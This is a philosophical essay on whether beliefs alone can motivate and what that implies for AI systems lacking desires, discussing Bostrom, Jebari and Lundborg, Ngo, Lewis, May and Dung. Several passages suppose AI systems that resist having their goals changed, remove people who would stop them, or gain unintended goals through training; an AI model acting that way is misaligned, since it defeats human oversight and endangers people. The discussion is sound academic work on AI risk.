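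Bostrom also suggests that someone might build a very intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to human beliefs or desires. Danaher finds this hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as corresponding to a belief or desire, but he accepts that it may be possible.

Danaher thinks that Bostrom "wisely avoids" relying on the Humean theory, since the theory may be false. A commenter on *Superintelligence 9*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, thought the theory was correct and that Bostrom's distance from it was "splitting hairs". The commenter argued that motives are strong or weak only relative to one another, so if a desire could override motivating beliefs, those beliefs motivate only weakly. The Humean theory would then be false but close enough to the truth. The commenter also argued that if an agent can be highly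 intelligent without motivating beliefs, the thoughts it uses to predict events are separate from the thoughts that motivate it. That separation is much of what Humeans mean by distinguishing beliefs from desires.

The Humean theory and the orthogonality thesis often lead to the same predictions about a particular machine, but they are different claims. The Humean theory is about *every* belief of every agent it covers, whereas the orthogonality thesis requires only that *some* possible agent combines a given level of intelligence with a given goal. Suppose that moral beliefs strongly motivate most people on their own, but that an engineer could build a machine with an even stronger desire for paperclips. The Humean theory would then be false, and not even close to true of people, but the orthogonality thesis could still be true. It could also be true if nobody who held moral beliefs could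 resist acting on them, but some highly intelligent machines never formed such beliefs.

If these ways around the objection fail, the Humean theory matters much more to the thesis. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of his graph. An Oxford University Press blog post (2015) considers the even stranger possibility that a superintelligence might discover a cosmic purpose, and that knowing this purpose reliably changes the desires of every rational agent. The author adds that machines able to reprogram themselves might change their motives much more completely than people can.

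The orthogonality thesis also has a stronger form. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* compares a superintelligence that wants paperclips for their own sake with one that makes them because someone pays it. If the first machine could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless paperclips are, it might plan worse than the paid machine, which could notice this and still make them. According to the strong form, the first machine has no such handicap. This is a further claim about how minds work, and it doesn't follow from the claim that beliefs alone never motivate.

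### An AI with no goals at all

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't show that intelligence can exist without goals, though people sometimes take it to. The thesis holds that, more or less, any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. It therefore covers only agents that have some final goal, whereas a highly intelligent but motivationally inert AI would have none. Someone could accept that great intelligence is compatible with any goal and still think that it requires some goal, just as a car can be painted any colour but must have some colour.

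In his most alien example, Bostrom imagines a system without anything that clearly corresponds to human beliefs or desires, but he still supposes that its designers could make it pursue any final goal. Such a system would lack desires in the human form, but it would have a goal, so it would not be inert. A machine with a very modest goal would also have a goal. Even if that goal was only never to act, the machine might have a reason to stop people from changing it into one that acts.

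A definition of intelligence can also settle prematurely whether a capable AI could lack motivation. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to change the world in accordance with its desires. By that definition, a system with no desires has no intelligence, however well it proves theorems or forecasts storms. In *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that this definition resembles Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's but differs from it. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments, each of which supplies its own goal as a score. A system can do well on that measure by pursuing goals that come from outside it, so their definition leaves open whether a capable system could have no goals of its own.

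### From what is possible to what is likely

Even if a desireless AI is possible, the Humean theory implies nothing about how often training would produce one. Two people who accept the theory could still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives lasting goals to nearly every model or only rarely does so. Their disagreement would be about networks and training methods. Bostrom similarly says in a note to his paper that a combination of intelligence and goal may be logically possible without being easy to build.

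*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people writing about AI risk often defend the modest claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together, then write as if they had shown that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated in practice, so that a well-meaning AI would be extremely unlikely. Someone could make the same mistake in the other direction by arguing that a highly intelligent system could lack desires, then assuming that an ordinary language model lacks them.

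According to the Humean theory, reasoning can produce a desire only from an earlier desire. No animal or machine has existed forever, so any that has desires must have had a first one, and the theory requires that it came from something other than reasoning. For a newborn animal, that was natural selection and the growth of its brain. For a machine, the obvious candidates are its program and its training.

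### AlphaZero and productive desires

Jebari and Lundborg use the same picture of belief and desire to argue that an AI with a narrow job can't accidentally turn into a general agent, as some fear, just by getting better at processing information. A general agent is one that can act in many different kinds of situation. They compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations, since a better map makes a destination easier to reach but never supplies one.

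Their main idea is the *productive desire*, and they treat productivity as a matter of degree. A desire is more productive if it can direct behaviour in more varied situations, usually by combining with beliefs to produce new, more specific desires. For example, a rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it leads the rabbit to want the salad it believes is nearby.

Jebari and Lundborg describe AlphaZero as wanting to arrange the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position, according to the rules. This desire can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but no desire unrelated to the board. They distinguish it from a desire to win chess matches. If AlphaZero had that desire and knew enough about the world, they say, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

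A desire to maximize the number of paperclips sounds as narrow as a desire to win at chess, but they count it as very productive because it can lead to many other desires. A machine with this desire that learned that people wanted to stop it might come to want those people out of the way. It would also want to beat AlphaZero at chess if it thought that would get it more paperclips. AlphaZero could never come to want paperclips as a way of winning at chess.

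The argument can be set out in steps:

1. An agent can get a new desire only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
2. A desire can't produce another desire more productive than itself.
3. A general agent needs productive desires.
4. So an agent with only unproductive desires can't become a general agent through its own self-improvement.

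Jebari and Lundborg support the first step by appealing to direction of fit. I can check a belief that it is raining by looking out of the window, but nothing I see there can confirm a wish for rain. They conclude that only another desire could lead me to want rain. This is too strong if it covers every way of coming to want something, since someone who grew up with droughts might come to love rain without reasoning their way to it. But the first step, as stated in their abstract, allows for outside influences like this.

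The second step is nearly true by definition. Suppose a chess program wants to win and works out that it could search further with more computing power. It might then want computing power, and that desire would direct its behaviour in many settings outside chess. Jebari and Lundborg would say that its original desire must already have been productive, since it produced this one. That is consistent, but to know that the program will remain a narrow agent, we would have to know that its desire is about arranging pieces on the board and not about winning. We can't tell which it is from a record of its games.

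Jebari and Lundborg apply the distinction to a game described by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a computer controls a character who earns points for saving sheep and can be killed by a wolf. Tegmark says that the computer acquires a desire to keep the character alive. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has only learned a sequence of moves that gets a high score, and that it wouldn't avoid other predators placed in the maze. Adding a new predator is a good way to test which description is right, but their reply predicts the result for one particular program. A program trained with many kinds of predator might well avoid a new one. We can't tell from the Humean argument which kind of program a given training run will produce.

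Jebari and Lundborg also consider "Iron Ore AI", an imaginary machine that looks specialized but really wants to produce pig iron from iron ore. At first it knows too little to do much, but as it becomes more intelligent, it learns that there is ore under towns and starts planning to remove the people who live there. Jebari and Lundborg accept that this machine would be dangerous. They say it was a general agent all along and that nobody is likely to build one by mistake, though they don't try to prove this. A reader commenting on Ngo's reply objects that this makes the argument useless as a guide to risk, because it offers no way to tell an AlphaZero from an Iron Ore AI until the machine has done something dangerous.

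### Desires that come from training

Ngo's most important objection is that the argument fails to distinguish two ways of acquiring a desire. An agent can come to want something after working out that it would help it get what it already wants. But a change to the system itself can also create a desire, without any reasoning by the system. In his example, an AI being trained to play the strategy game StarCraft starts with random settings and wants nothing. By the end, it wants to win, because the training process has repeatedly adjusted its settings. Ngo adds that if desires could come only from earlier desires, nothing could explain how an AI got its first one.

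The adjustment itself shows why this isn't reasoning. In the simplest form of training, each adjustable number *w* in the network changes according to a rule:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the penalty for the network's errors, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The rule lowers the numbers that were increasing the penalty and raises the ones that were reducing it. Nothing in the rule is a belief or a desire of the network. The network doesn't reason from the penalty to a new desire, and it need not represent the penalty at all. Similarly, hunger makes a person want food without any inference.

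Sinhababu's second claim therefore allows this route, because it restricts only desires that change "as the conclusion of reasoning". It doesn't apply to changes made by a training algorithm or caused by hunger. A Humean can agree with everything in Ngo's StarCraft example, but the example assumes an answer to whether real training produces desires, which is a question for experiments on trained networks.

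Jebari and Lundborg could reply that training is an outside influence, like a programmer. They write in their abstract that human beings could in principle create general agency in an AI, but that a non-general AI couldn't produce it through self-improvement. Ngo thinks that whether training counts as an outside influence depends on an arbitrary choice about where the agent ends. We can describe the StarCraft player as a *policy*, which chooses actions, and a separate *optimizer*, which adjusts the policy. Or we can describe the two as parts of one agent, which then became more general by its own internal workings. If Jebari and Lundborg answered that the optimizer and an untrained policy already make up a general agent, Ngo would say they were stretching the term, because an optimizer is a simple, blind process that can give rise to general agents without being one.

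Petersen sets out an argument which implies that no system can learn a final goal, and this might seem to support Jebari and Lundborg. He treats the implication as a problem to solve, and proposes blending many simpler values into a complex final value that a system could learn. But he also cites Bostrom's view that a reinforcement learner never gets new final values, only better estimates of how to earn its fixed reward. If the optimizer is part of the agent, one can say that the whole agent aimed at a high score from the start and that wanting to win at StarCraft was always a means to it. But developers usually deploy the trained policy without the optimizer, and the policy might then go on pursuing victory in games that nobody scores. In that case it has a desire that it lacked when its settings were random, even if Petersen's definition doesn't allow us to say that it learned the desire.

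The two sides also disagree about the simplest machines. Jebari and Lundborg attribute desires to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour. They say that a thermostat wants to turn on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a certain reading, though it has no desire about how warm the room is. They also say that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to turn at a random angle when it bumps into something. Ngo thinks these descriptions add nothing to saying that someone designed the machines to work that way, and he worries that the same approach would attribute desires to rocks. A reader of his reply suggests a clearer contrast, between a robot whose code simply makes it twitch and one that tries to twitch as many times as possible before someone destroys it. Only the second would have a reason to avoid being destroyed. Ngo regards this part of the dispute as mostly verbal, but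 it affects what "motivationally inert" means, since on Jebari and Lundborg's usage even a thermostat isn't inert.

Neither side appears to have taken the exchange further, but their conclusions are more compatible than it suggests. Jebari and Lundborg are right that a system that has fixed settings and can only reason won't arrive at a wholly new final desire, if the Humean theory holds for it. Ngo is right that this gives little reassurance about systems that people train. Jebari and Lundborg foresaw part of this problem. They compare natural selection to a programmer and accept that a similar process could make an AI more general, but they thought it would be slow unless researchers guided it towards particular traits. Reinforcement learning on a wide variety of tasks is guided in that way, and developers now use it to build general agents.

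Whether a tool AI stays free of desires therefore depends on whether *D*₀ was empty when training ended. If it was, and nothing except the model's own reasoning changes the model afterwards, it can study human ambition indefinitely without acquiring any. If training left even a weak final desire, reasoning can turn it into many instrumental ones. And if the developers later retrain the model on its users' ratings, they may give it a desire that it didn't have when they first checked.

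## Theories on which some beliefs motivate by themselves

If the Humean theory is right about reasoning, a system that starts with no desires can't acquire one by reasoning. Anti-Humeans think some beliefs can supply the missing motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the Humean view as probably still dominant, but lists seven prominent philosophers who reject it, including Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon.

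Philosophers who think some beliefs motivate by themselves disagree about how they do so. Some hold that believing it is right to keep a promise moves a person directly, so action doesn't always require a desire. Others hold that the belief first produces a desire to keep the promise, and the desire then motivates the action. This second view contradicts only the claim that reasoning can't produce a desire from beliefs alone. On either view, a machine with no desires might become motivated by learning something.

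### Prudence, perception and reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel started from prudence. Someone who will be in Rome in six weeks will have a reason to speak Italian then, so he has a reason to start learning it now, whether or not he feels like it. Nagel thought altruism was similar. Another person's pain gives me a reason to relieve it, because I am only one person among others who are equally real. He granted that anyone who acts on such a reason wants to do so, but wrote that the desire "simply follows from the fact that these considerations motivate me". On this view, we can attribute to the traveller a desire to learn Italian because his reason moved him, so the desire need not have come first. Bromwich (2009) quotes Nagel's passage with approval in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*.

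This is a good answer to Smith's argument, because that argument doesn't show where a desire came from. But a Humean can reply that the traveller already cared about his own future. People differ in how much they care about their futures, which would explain why many travellers who know they will need Italian never open a textbook. Nagel can call these travellers irrational, but that criticism doesn't explain what they do.

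McDowell thinks virtuous people understand situations differently from the rest of us. Suppose two guests at a party notice a newcomer standing alone, and only one goes over to talk to him. A Humean would say that the guests have the same belief but different desires. On McDowell's view, the kind guest understands the newcomer's situation in a way that the other doesn't, so the other guest's failure to be moved is a failure of understanding. Humeans reply that being virtuous includes having good desires, which explain why the kind guest is so reliable. McDowell also needs an independent way to check what the other guest understands, because a confidence trickster might understand the newcomer's loneliness very well without being moved to help him.

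Some anti-Humeans think that moral beliefs are besires, single states that are both beliefs and desires. Smith objects that it would be incoherent for one state to have both directions of fit. Margaret Little and Bromwich answer that the two directions can concern different things. The belief that adultery is wrong tends to disappear if its holder finds a decisive reason to think it false. But it disposes her to be faithful, not to make it true that adultery is wrong, so the two directions don't conflict. Smith also objects that people sometimes still believe that something is right after losing all motivation to do it, which would be impossible if the belief and the desire were one state.

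Christine Korsgaard and Scanlon explain motivation mainly by the recognition of reasons. For Korsgaard, a person who sees that she has a reason to act is moved by it, unless she is being irrational. For Scanlon, someone who reluctantly gives a friend bad news can be moved by the thought that he should, without the aversion that Sinhababu suggests.

Anti-Humeans can respond with a case based on one by Warren Quinn, about a man who turns on any radio that is off, though he doesn't mind silence and sees nothing good in having the radio on. He has a desire in the thin sense of a disposition, but it doesn't make sense of what he does, apparently because he doesn't believe that anything counts in favour of turning radios on. Friedrich (2013), in *Belief and Motivation*, argues that the dispute depends on whether a belief can make it rational to be motivated. He thinks it can, because rationality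 requires people to be motivated to do what they believe they have most reason to do. A Humean could accept this requirement and still deny that the belief produces the motivation, since people often fail to do what rationality requires.

### Beliefs about what is good or right

Joshua May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, accepts that every intentional action involves a desire, and his view does not rely on besires. He denies only that the desire must come from an earlier one. He alters Darwall's story of Roberta so that, after the film, she comes to believe that she has a moral obligation to help the textile workers, and this belief causes her to volunteer. People often cite only such a belief when they explain an action. When Charlie Crist, then governor of Florida, proposed a pardon for the singer Jim Morrison, he said he simply thought it was the right thing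 to do.

May counts more than 35 million web results for phrases like "because she thought it was the right thing to do", compared with 4.5 million for phrases like "because he wanted to do the right thing". These counts are weak evidence about what causes action, because people leave out what is obvious. Someone who says she took an umbrella because it was raining doesn't add that she wanted to stay dry. May uses the counts only to argue that Humeans have the burden of proof.

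A Humean has to say which earlier desire Roberta had, and one candidate is a desire to do whatever is right. Smith thinks this misdescribes good people, who care directly about justice and the welfare of those they love. He calls it a "fetish" to care only about doing right, whatever that turns out to be. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies that a desire to be moral might first lead someone to help, and that the desire to help might later stop depending on the desire to be moral.

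May instead gives Roberta a *disposition* to come to want whatever she believes is right. He argues that the disposition isn't itself a desire, because it has no content and specifies no goal. A Humean may suspect that it is really a desire to do right. But the two could lead to different behaviour, because someone who wants to do right has a reason to find out what is right, whereas someone with only the disposition might never ask.

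James Lenman objects that wanting to help just because you believe you should would be as hard to understand as wanting to put parsley on the moon because there is none there. May answers that believing an act is right shows why it seemed worth doing to the person, while believing the moon has no parsley doesn't show why anyone would want to put some there.

In *Moral Motivation*, Michael Huemer tries to explain why the Humean theory seems so plausible. If I believe that the airport train is about to leave, I can't work out whether to board from that belief alone, because I might want to reach the airport or to avoid it. Huemer thinks that Humeans notice this about descriptive beliefs and wrongly extend it to evaluative ones. If I believe that going to the airport would be *good*, I can work out what to do. He is right that evaluative beliefs pick out goals, but someone can hold such a belief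 without having the goal. For example, a reader can believe a guidebook that calls a museum excellent and feel no inclination to go.

Alex Gregory holds the more radical view that a desire simply is a belief that one has a reason to bring something about. According to a review in *Mind* of his book *Desire as Belief*, only beliefs about one's *own* reasons count. My belief that a friend ought to call his mother doesn't dispose me to do anything unless I also think that I have a reason to remind him. The reviewer objects with the case of a hot, thirsty man who feels drawn to drink from a vat of red paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie. He knows he has no reason to drink it, but he seems to want to. Gregory could say that the man has contradictory beliefs or that the inclination isn't really a desire, but neither answer is very natural. McCormack (2023) argues in *Desire-as-belief and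 evidence sensitivity* that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence.

### Bromwich on ordinary beliefs

Anyone who says that only evaluative beliefs motivate has to explain what makes those beliefs special. Bromwich avoids having to explain this by arguing that all beliefs can motivate. Suppose David believes that the knives and forks are on the table, and Carole asks him whether they are. If nothing interferes, he will say yes. If he wouldn't, it would be hard to understand in what sense he believed it. Bromwich's *minimal thesis* is that a person believes that *p* only if they would say yes when asked whether *p*, other things being equal.

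A Humean will say that David also wants to be honest or helpful. Bromwich accepts that both explanations fit so far and tries to decide between them with another case. Suppose David hears the question, knows the answer and stays silent. On the Humean view, his lack of a desire to answer would be enough to explain his silence. We would find that odd and look for a desire *not* to answer. If the Humean says that everyone has a standing desire to cooperate in conversation, Bromwich points to a three-year-old who admits to having jam on her hands and is unlikely to have such a sophisticated desire. Bromwich also cites the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory that holding inconsistent beliefs feels bad, and that people try to reduce this feeling much as they try to reduce hunger.

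These arguments don't clearly favor either view. The child may want attention or approval, and it can want these without any idea of what a conversation is. The comparison with hunger fits the Humean theory, because wanting to be rid of a bad feeling is an ordinary aversion.

### People who judge and are not moved

An *amoralist* seems to understand morality, sincerely says that something is wrong, and doesn't care. If such people are possible, moral belief doesn't necessarily motivate. *Motivational internalists*, who think it necessarily does, usually say the amoralist isn't making a real moral judgement. For example, a criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may tell the judge that what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong.

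This answer is less convincing in another case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A woman spends 20 years helping the sick and poor because she believes she ought to. She then decides she has done enough and loses her motivation, but still believes she ought to help. She isn't depressed, and she clearly knows what "ought" means. Some internalists have responded by weakening their claim. On the weaker version, a judgement counts as moral if the person's related judgements, such as her earlier ones, came with motivation.

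The listless person is a related case. Michael Stocker observed that depression can leave people's view of what is good intact while removing their motivation to pursue it. Bromwich objects that depressed people may no longer fully believe or understand what they say, because studies find that they also have irrational thoughts and see themselves and their futures too negatively. This is a fair warning, but a gloomy outlook doesn't show that someone has stopped believing they should answer a friend's letter. Some depressed people reproach themselves for failing to do such things.

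Adina Roskies looked for real amoralists among patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients reason about moral questions at a normal level but don't reliably act on their answers, and they lack the usual skin response to emotionally charged stimuli. Critics reply that the patients may lack moral concepts, or may in fact be motivated. Timothy Schroeder and colleagues reviewed the neuroscience of motivation and concluded that the evidence fits theories on which action begins with desire better than theories on which action begins with moral belief, though they acknowledged that the science was incomplete.

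These cases are a serious problem only for the strongest anti-Humean theories. Russ Shafer-Landau thinks that moral beliefs can motivate without help from a desire, but that exhaustion, depression or a strong contrary impulse can stop them from doing so. May's view also allows for people who believe and aren't moved, since some people might lack the disposition he describes. But if belief and motivation are connected this loosely, we could know that a machine had a moral belief without knowing whether the belief would move it.

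### Lewis's proof against "Desire as Belief"

In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, David Lewis (1999) used the mathematics of rational choice to try to refute one anti-Humean theory. He begins with an opponent's example. A philosophy department has to choose between Neiss, your friendly and sensible old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that your desire for the best candidate can move you even though it brings no enthusiasm.

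The theory he set out to refute holds that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Let *A*° be the proposition that *A* is good, *P* her probabilities, and *V*(*A*) the strength of her desire for *A*, measured from 0 to 1. Then, for every *A* and whatever she has learned so far:

*V*(*A*) = *P*(*A*°)

Write *V*′ and *P*′ for her desires and probabilities after she learns that *A* is true. In its simpler 1996 form, the proof goes as follows:

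1. Learning that *A* is true doesn't change how desirable she finds it, so *V*′(*A*) = *V*(*A*). This is known as Invariance.
2. She updates her beliefs in the standard Bayesian way, so *P*′(*A*°) = *P*(*A*° | *A*), the probability that *A* is good given that *A* is true.
3. The theory still applies after she learns *A*, so *V*′(*A*) = *P*′(*A*°).
4. Therefore *P*(*A*° | *A*) = *P*′(*A*°) = *V*′(*A*) = *V*(*A*) = *P*(*A*°).

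The last line means that *A* and *A*° are independent, so learning whether *A* is true must not change her confidence that *A* is good. Since the theory applies at all times, they must stay independent whatever she learns, which is impossible except in trivial cases.

Suppose *A* is that the council will build a footbridge, and she gives the four possible cases equal probability:

| | The bridge would be good | The bridge would not be good |
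|---|---|---|
| The council builds it | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The council doesn't build it | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The probability that the bridge would be good is 1/2 overall. It is also 1/2 given that the council builds it, since the top row is evenly split. So *A* and *A*° are independent, and the theory sets her desire for the bridge at 1/2.

A reliable official who knows the facts now tells her that the council will build the bridge, or that the bridge would be good, or both. This rules out the bottom right case and leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The top row is still evenly split, so the probability that the bridge would be good, given that the council builds it, remains 1/2. But the overall probability that it would be good has risen to 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

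Her desire for the bridge must therefore rise to 2/3. If she then hears that the council is going to build it, her desire must fall back to 1/2, although by Invariance this news shouldn't change it. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If *A* and *A*° start out independent with probabilities *a* and *g*, both between 0 and 1, learning that at least one is true leaves *P*(*A*° | *A*) at *g* but raises *P*(*A*°) to *g*/(*a* + *g* − *ag*), which is always greater than *g*. Lewis concluded that it was better to give up the theory than Bayesian updating.

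### Replies to the proof

Huw Price proposed that the strength of a desire should match a conditional probability:

*V*(*A*) = *P*(*A*° | *A*)

This is "desire as conditional belief", and in the footbridge example it gives 1/2 both before and after the official speaks. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's response. Lewis argued that Price's formula amounts to *V*(*A*) = *P*(*G* | *A*), where *G* is the proposition that something objectively good happens. If so, any two rational people who start with the same probabilities and have the same evidence must want the same things. Lewis didn't try to refute this view, but he called it "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". His target was a weaker view, on which each person's beliefs determine her desires but equally rational and well-informed people can still want different things. Campbell thinks Price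 could answer by letting *G* vary from person to person.

Campbell also argues that Lewis's proof assumes what it needs to prove. He derives that if the original theory is true, the probability of *A*° always equals the probability that something good happens given *A*. Learning *A* can't change a probability that already takes *A* as given. The table lets *A*° vary independently of *A*, which someone who accepts the theory should reject. Campbell admits that Lewis could respond with an earlier argument of his own, that no proposition can always have a probability equal to a given conditional probability, but points out that this would be a different proof and that philosophers dispute it.

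Another reply is that Invariance is false. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, the desirability of *A* is roughly how welcome the news of *A* would be. If I have a 10% chance of winning a prize, the news that I have won might be worth 9 units and the news that I have lost −1, which average to zero (0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0). If my chance rises to 90%, the news of a win is worth only 1 unit, because I already expected it, and once I am certain it is worth nothing. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) makes this objection, but shows that the theory fails even without Invariance if there are only two levels of goodness.

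A better theory allows more levels of goodness. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person desires something to the extent of its *expected* goodness, which is the average of how good it might be, weighted by probability. He thinks both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept this. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* finds the proposal consistent with decision theory as long as the content of propositions about value isn't fixed. But *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* gives a new proof that Broome's proposal, combined with three other reasonable conditions, holds only in trivial cases.

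In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) suggest that what counts as good may depend partly on a person's state of mind. When the official speaks, *A*° might then become a different proposition, with exactly the probability needed to match her desire. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it "too easy", since someone can always choose a proposition with the right probability after the fact. Hájek and Pettit answer that some established ethical theories independently imply that goodness or rightness varies in this way.

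Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, instead separate facts about what happens from facts about what is good. If the two are independent, learning only about what happens never disturbs the match between desire and belief. The official's statement disturbs the match because it concerns both kinds of fact. Once she has learned something that links what will happen to what is good, it is no surprise if her evaluation of the bridge changes when she hears that the council will build it. Bradley and List conclude that Invariance is implausible in exactly the cases where Lewis's proof needs it.

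The proof therefore rules out at most an exact formula for ideally rational people. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that an anti-Humean could respond by denying that the proof applies to less idealized agents. May doesn't need this response, because he claims only that evaluative beliefs sometimes produce desires.

### Evaluative beliefs in a machine

Suppose a machine has no desires when its training ends, but is disposed, as May describes, to come to want whatever it believes is right. It would remain inert until it formed its first belief about what it should do, which would give it a desire. The machine would be a counterexample to the result that a system with no desires can't reason its way to one. Someone who examined it after training might find nothing wrong, because the disposition doesn't represent a goal.

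If only evaluative beliefs motivate, a machine with only descriptive beliefs might have no motivation. It could still know a great deal, including what people value, since "most voters think this tax is unfair" is a descriptive belief, while "this tax is unfair" is an evaluative one. On Gregory's view, the machine could even have beliefs about what people have reason to do and still lack motivation, as long as it had no beliefs about its own reasons.

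On Bromwich's view, no belief is certain to be inert. But her minimal thesis is about answering questions, which the designer of a tool AI wants the machine to do anyway. If the machine believed that a bridge was about to collapse, the thesis implies that it would say so when asked, other things being equal, but not that it would try to save anyone. So even if she is right that no machine with beliefs is strictly inert, a motive to answer questions looks fairly harmless.

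Much of what people want from a capable AI seems to require only descriptive beliefs. To forecast a referendum on assisted dying, a system has to predict which voters believe what and which arguments will change their minds, but it doesn't have to take a side. Similarly, "this alloy is better for aircraft wings" is a descriptive claim once an engineer has specified the required strength and weight. LawZero's Scientist AI would treat a moral claim in its training data as something someone said, not as a fact.

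The hardest case is a system that people ask for moral advice. It could predict what thoughtful people would conclude after long reflection, but the best way to make that prediction may be to work through the moral arguments itself. It could then be hard to tell whether the system had formed a prediction about other people's beliefs or a moral belief of its own.

### Dung on whether a superintelligence must be moral

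Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence could have morally bad goals. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a system better than humans at all other reasoning should also be better at moral reasoning, and so should be able to see that making paperclips isn't a worthwhile goal. Peter Railton adds that learning to respond to a situation's moral features may depend on the same abilities as learning to respond to its other features, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence.

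Dung replies that this shows at most that a superintelligence would be good at answering moral questions. It might write excellent ethics papers without caring about their recommendations. It could reconsider its goal of making paperclips, but it would have no motive to change that goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. This reply relies on the Humean idea that something can motivate a system only by serving goals it already has. Dung presents that idea, which May would reject, as the reasoning behind the orthogonality thesis, and his conclusion is conditional on its being true.

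People seem to reconsider and change their final goals. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. Alternatively, AI may differ from people, because training may give an AI its goals independently of its intelligence.

Dung also considers Olle Häggström's version of the motivating belief objection, which combines moral realism and internalism with the claim that a superintelligence could know the moral truths. In a 2020 survey, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. Dung notes that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists.

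He grants the strongest form of internalism for the sake of argument, but says it is only a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist can say that it never really judged killing to be wrong, but the machine is still just as intelligent and dangerous.

The same point is encouraging for tool AI, because a system with no desires might answer every moral question correctly. An internalist would deny that it was making sincere moral judgements, but its answers would be just as useful. The point doesn't help against May or Bromwich, who think that beliefs can bring about motivation, whatever we call them.

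Dung bases his positive case on reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system to do well on almost any reward function, the rule that assigns its score, including one that leads a game-playing program to move in circles collecting points. He takes the reward function to determine the system's final goal. That view is too simple if trained systems can end up pursuing something else. He leaves open whether training on such a wide variety of rewards could also make systems able to solve many kinds of real-world problems. He also cites Patrick Butlin's claim that systems trained purely by supervised learning, in which they learn to match given answers, can't have goals.

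If Butlin is right, a system with no goals might be more open to influence from moral beliefs than a paperclip maximizer. The maximizer's desire for paperclips could override any motivation a moral belief gave it. Without a competing goal, even a weak motive might be enough to make a system act.

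## Whether anything can have beliefs but no desires

A moral belief could give a machine without desires its first motive only if the machine could have beliefs before it had any desires. Many philosophers of mind think the idea of having beliefs without desires is incoherent, because they take having a belief to be partly a matter of using it to get what one wants.

### Belief as a guide to action

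In the late 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described a belief as a map by which we steer. One of his examples was a chicken that has learned to avoid a certain kind of caterpillar. Its belief that these caterpillars are poisonous consists in behaviour that is useful exactly when they are. But avoiding poison is useful only to a creature with some interest in staying well.

*Functionalism* extends this idea to the whole mind. It holds that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what it does, including how it affects other mental states. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, which defines belief and desire together. Someone desires an outcome if they are disposed to act in ways that would usually bring it about if their beliefs were true. Someone believes that *p* if they are disposed to act in ways that would usually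 satisfy their desires if *p* and their other beliefs were true.

The definitions of belief and desire each mention the other state because behaviour alone doesn't reveal either one. A woman who leaves her umbrella at home may expect dry weather and want to stay dry, or she may expect rain and want to get wet.

Now suppose a system has no desires for its behaviour to satisfy. If we count it as trivially meeting Stalnaker's condition for belief, it believes both that it will rain and that it won't. If we count it as never meeting the condition, it believes nothing. Either way, the definition can't separate things the system believes from things it doesn't.

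*Interpretationists* reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They hold that a creature has whatever beliefs and desires make rational sense of what it does and says. Donald Davidson thought that someone interpreting a stranger's language from scratch has to work out what the stranger means and believes at the same time. For Daniel Dennett, a believer is anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An interpreter who could find no desires in a creature could not explain why it did one thing rather than another, and so would have no reason to credit it with beliefs.

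Functionalists could weaken the definition by saying that a belief is a state that *would* guide action if its holder had desires. Something could then have beliefs but no desires. However, this definition also seems to count the entries in a tide table as beliefs, since they would guide the actions of anyone who used the table. Functionalists would need a further condition to distinguish a system that has beliefs from one that only stores information.

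### Representing the world without wanting anything

Other theories explain, without mentioning desire, how a state can be about the world. Fred Dretske argued that a state represents something when its job is to carry information about that thing, as a fuel gauge's needle represents the level of petrol. Ruth Millikan explained such jobs by their history, in which natural selection kept certain internal states because creatures did well when those states matched the world. Her account still requires some mechanism that uses the state, but that mechanism need not have desires.

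A state's role in reasoning may also help determine what it is about. A system that infers "this wire conducts electricity" from "this wire is copper" and "copper conducts electricity" is treating "this wire is copper" as a claim about copper. Some versions of this theory also count the state's effects on action, but someone who argues that a system can know things without desiring anything can leave those effects out.

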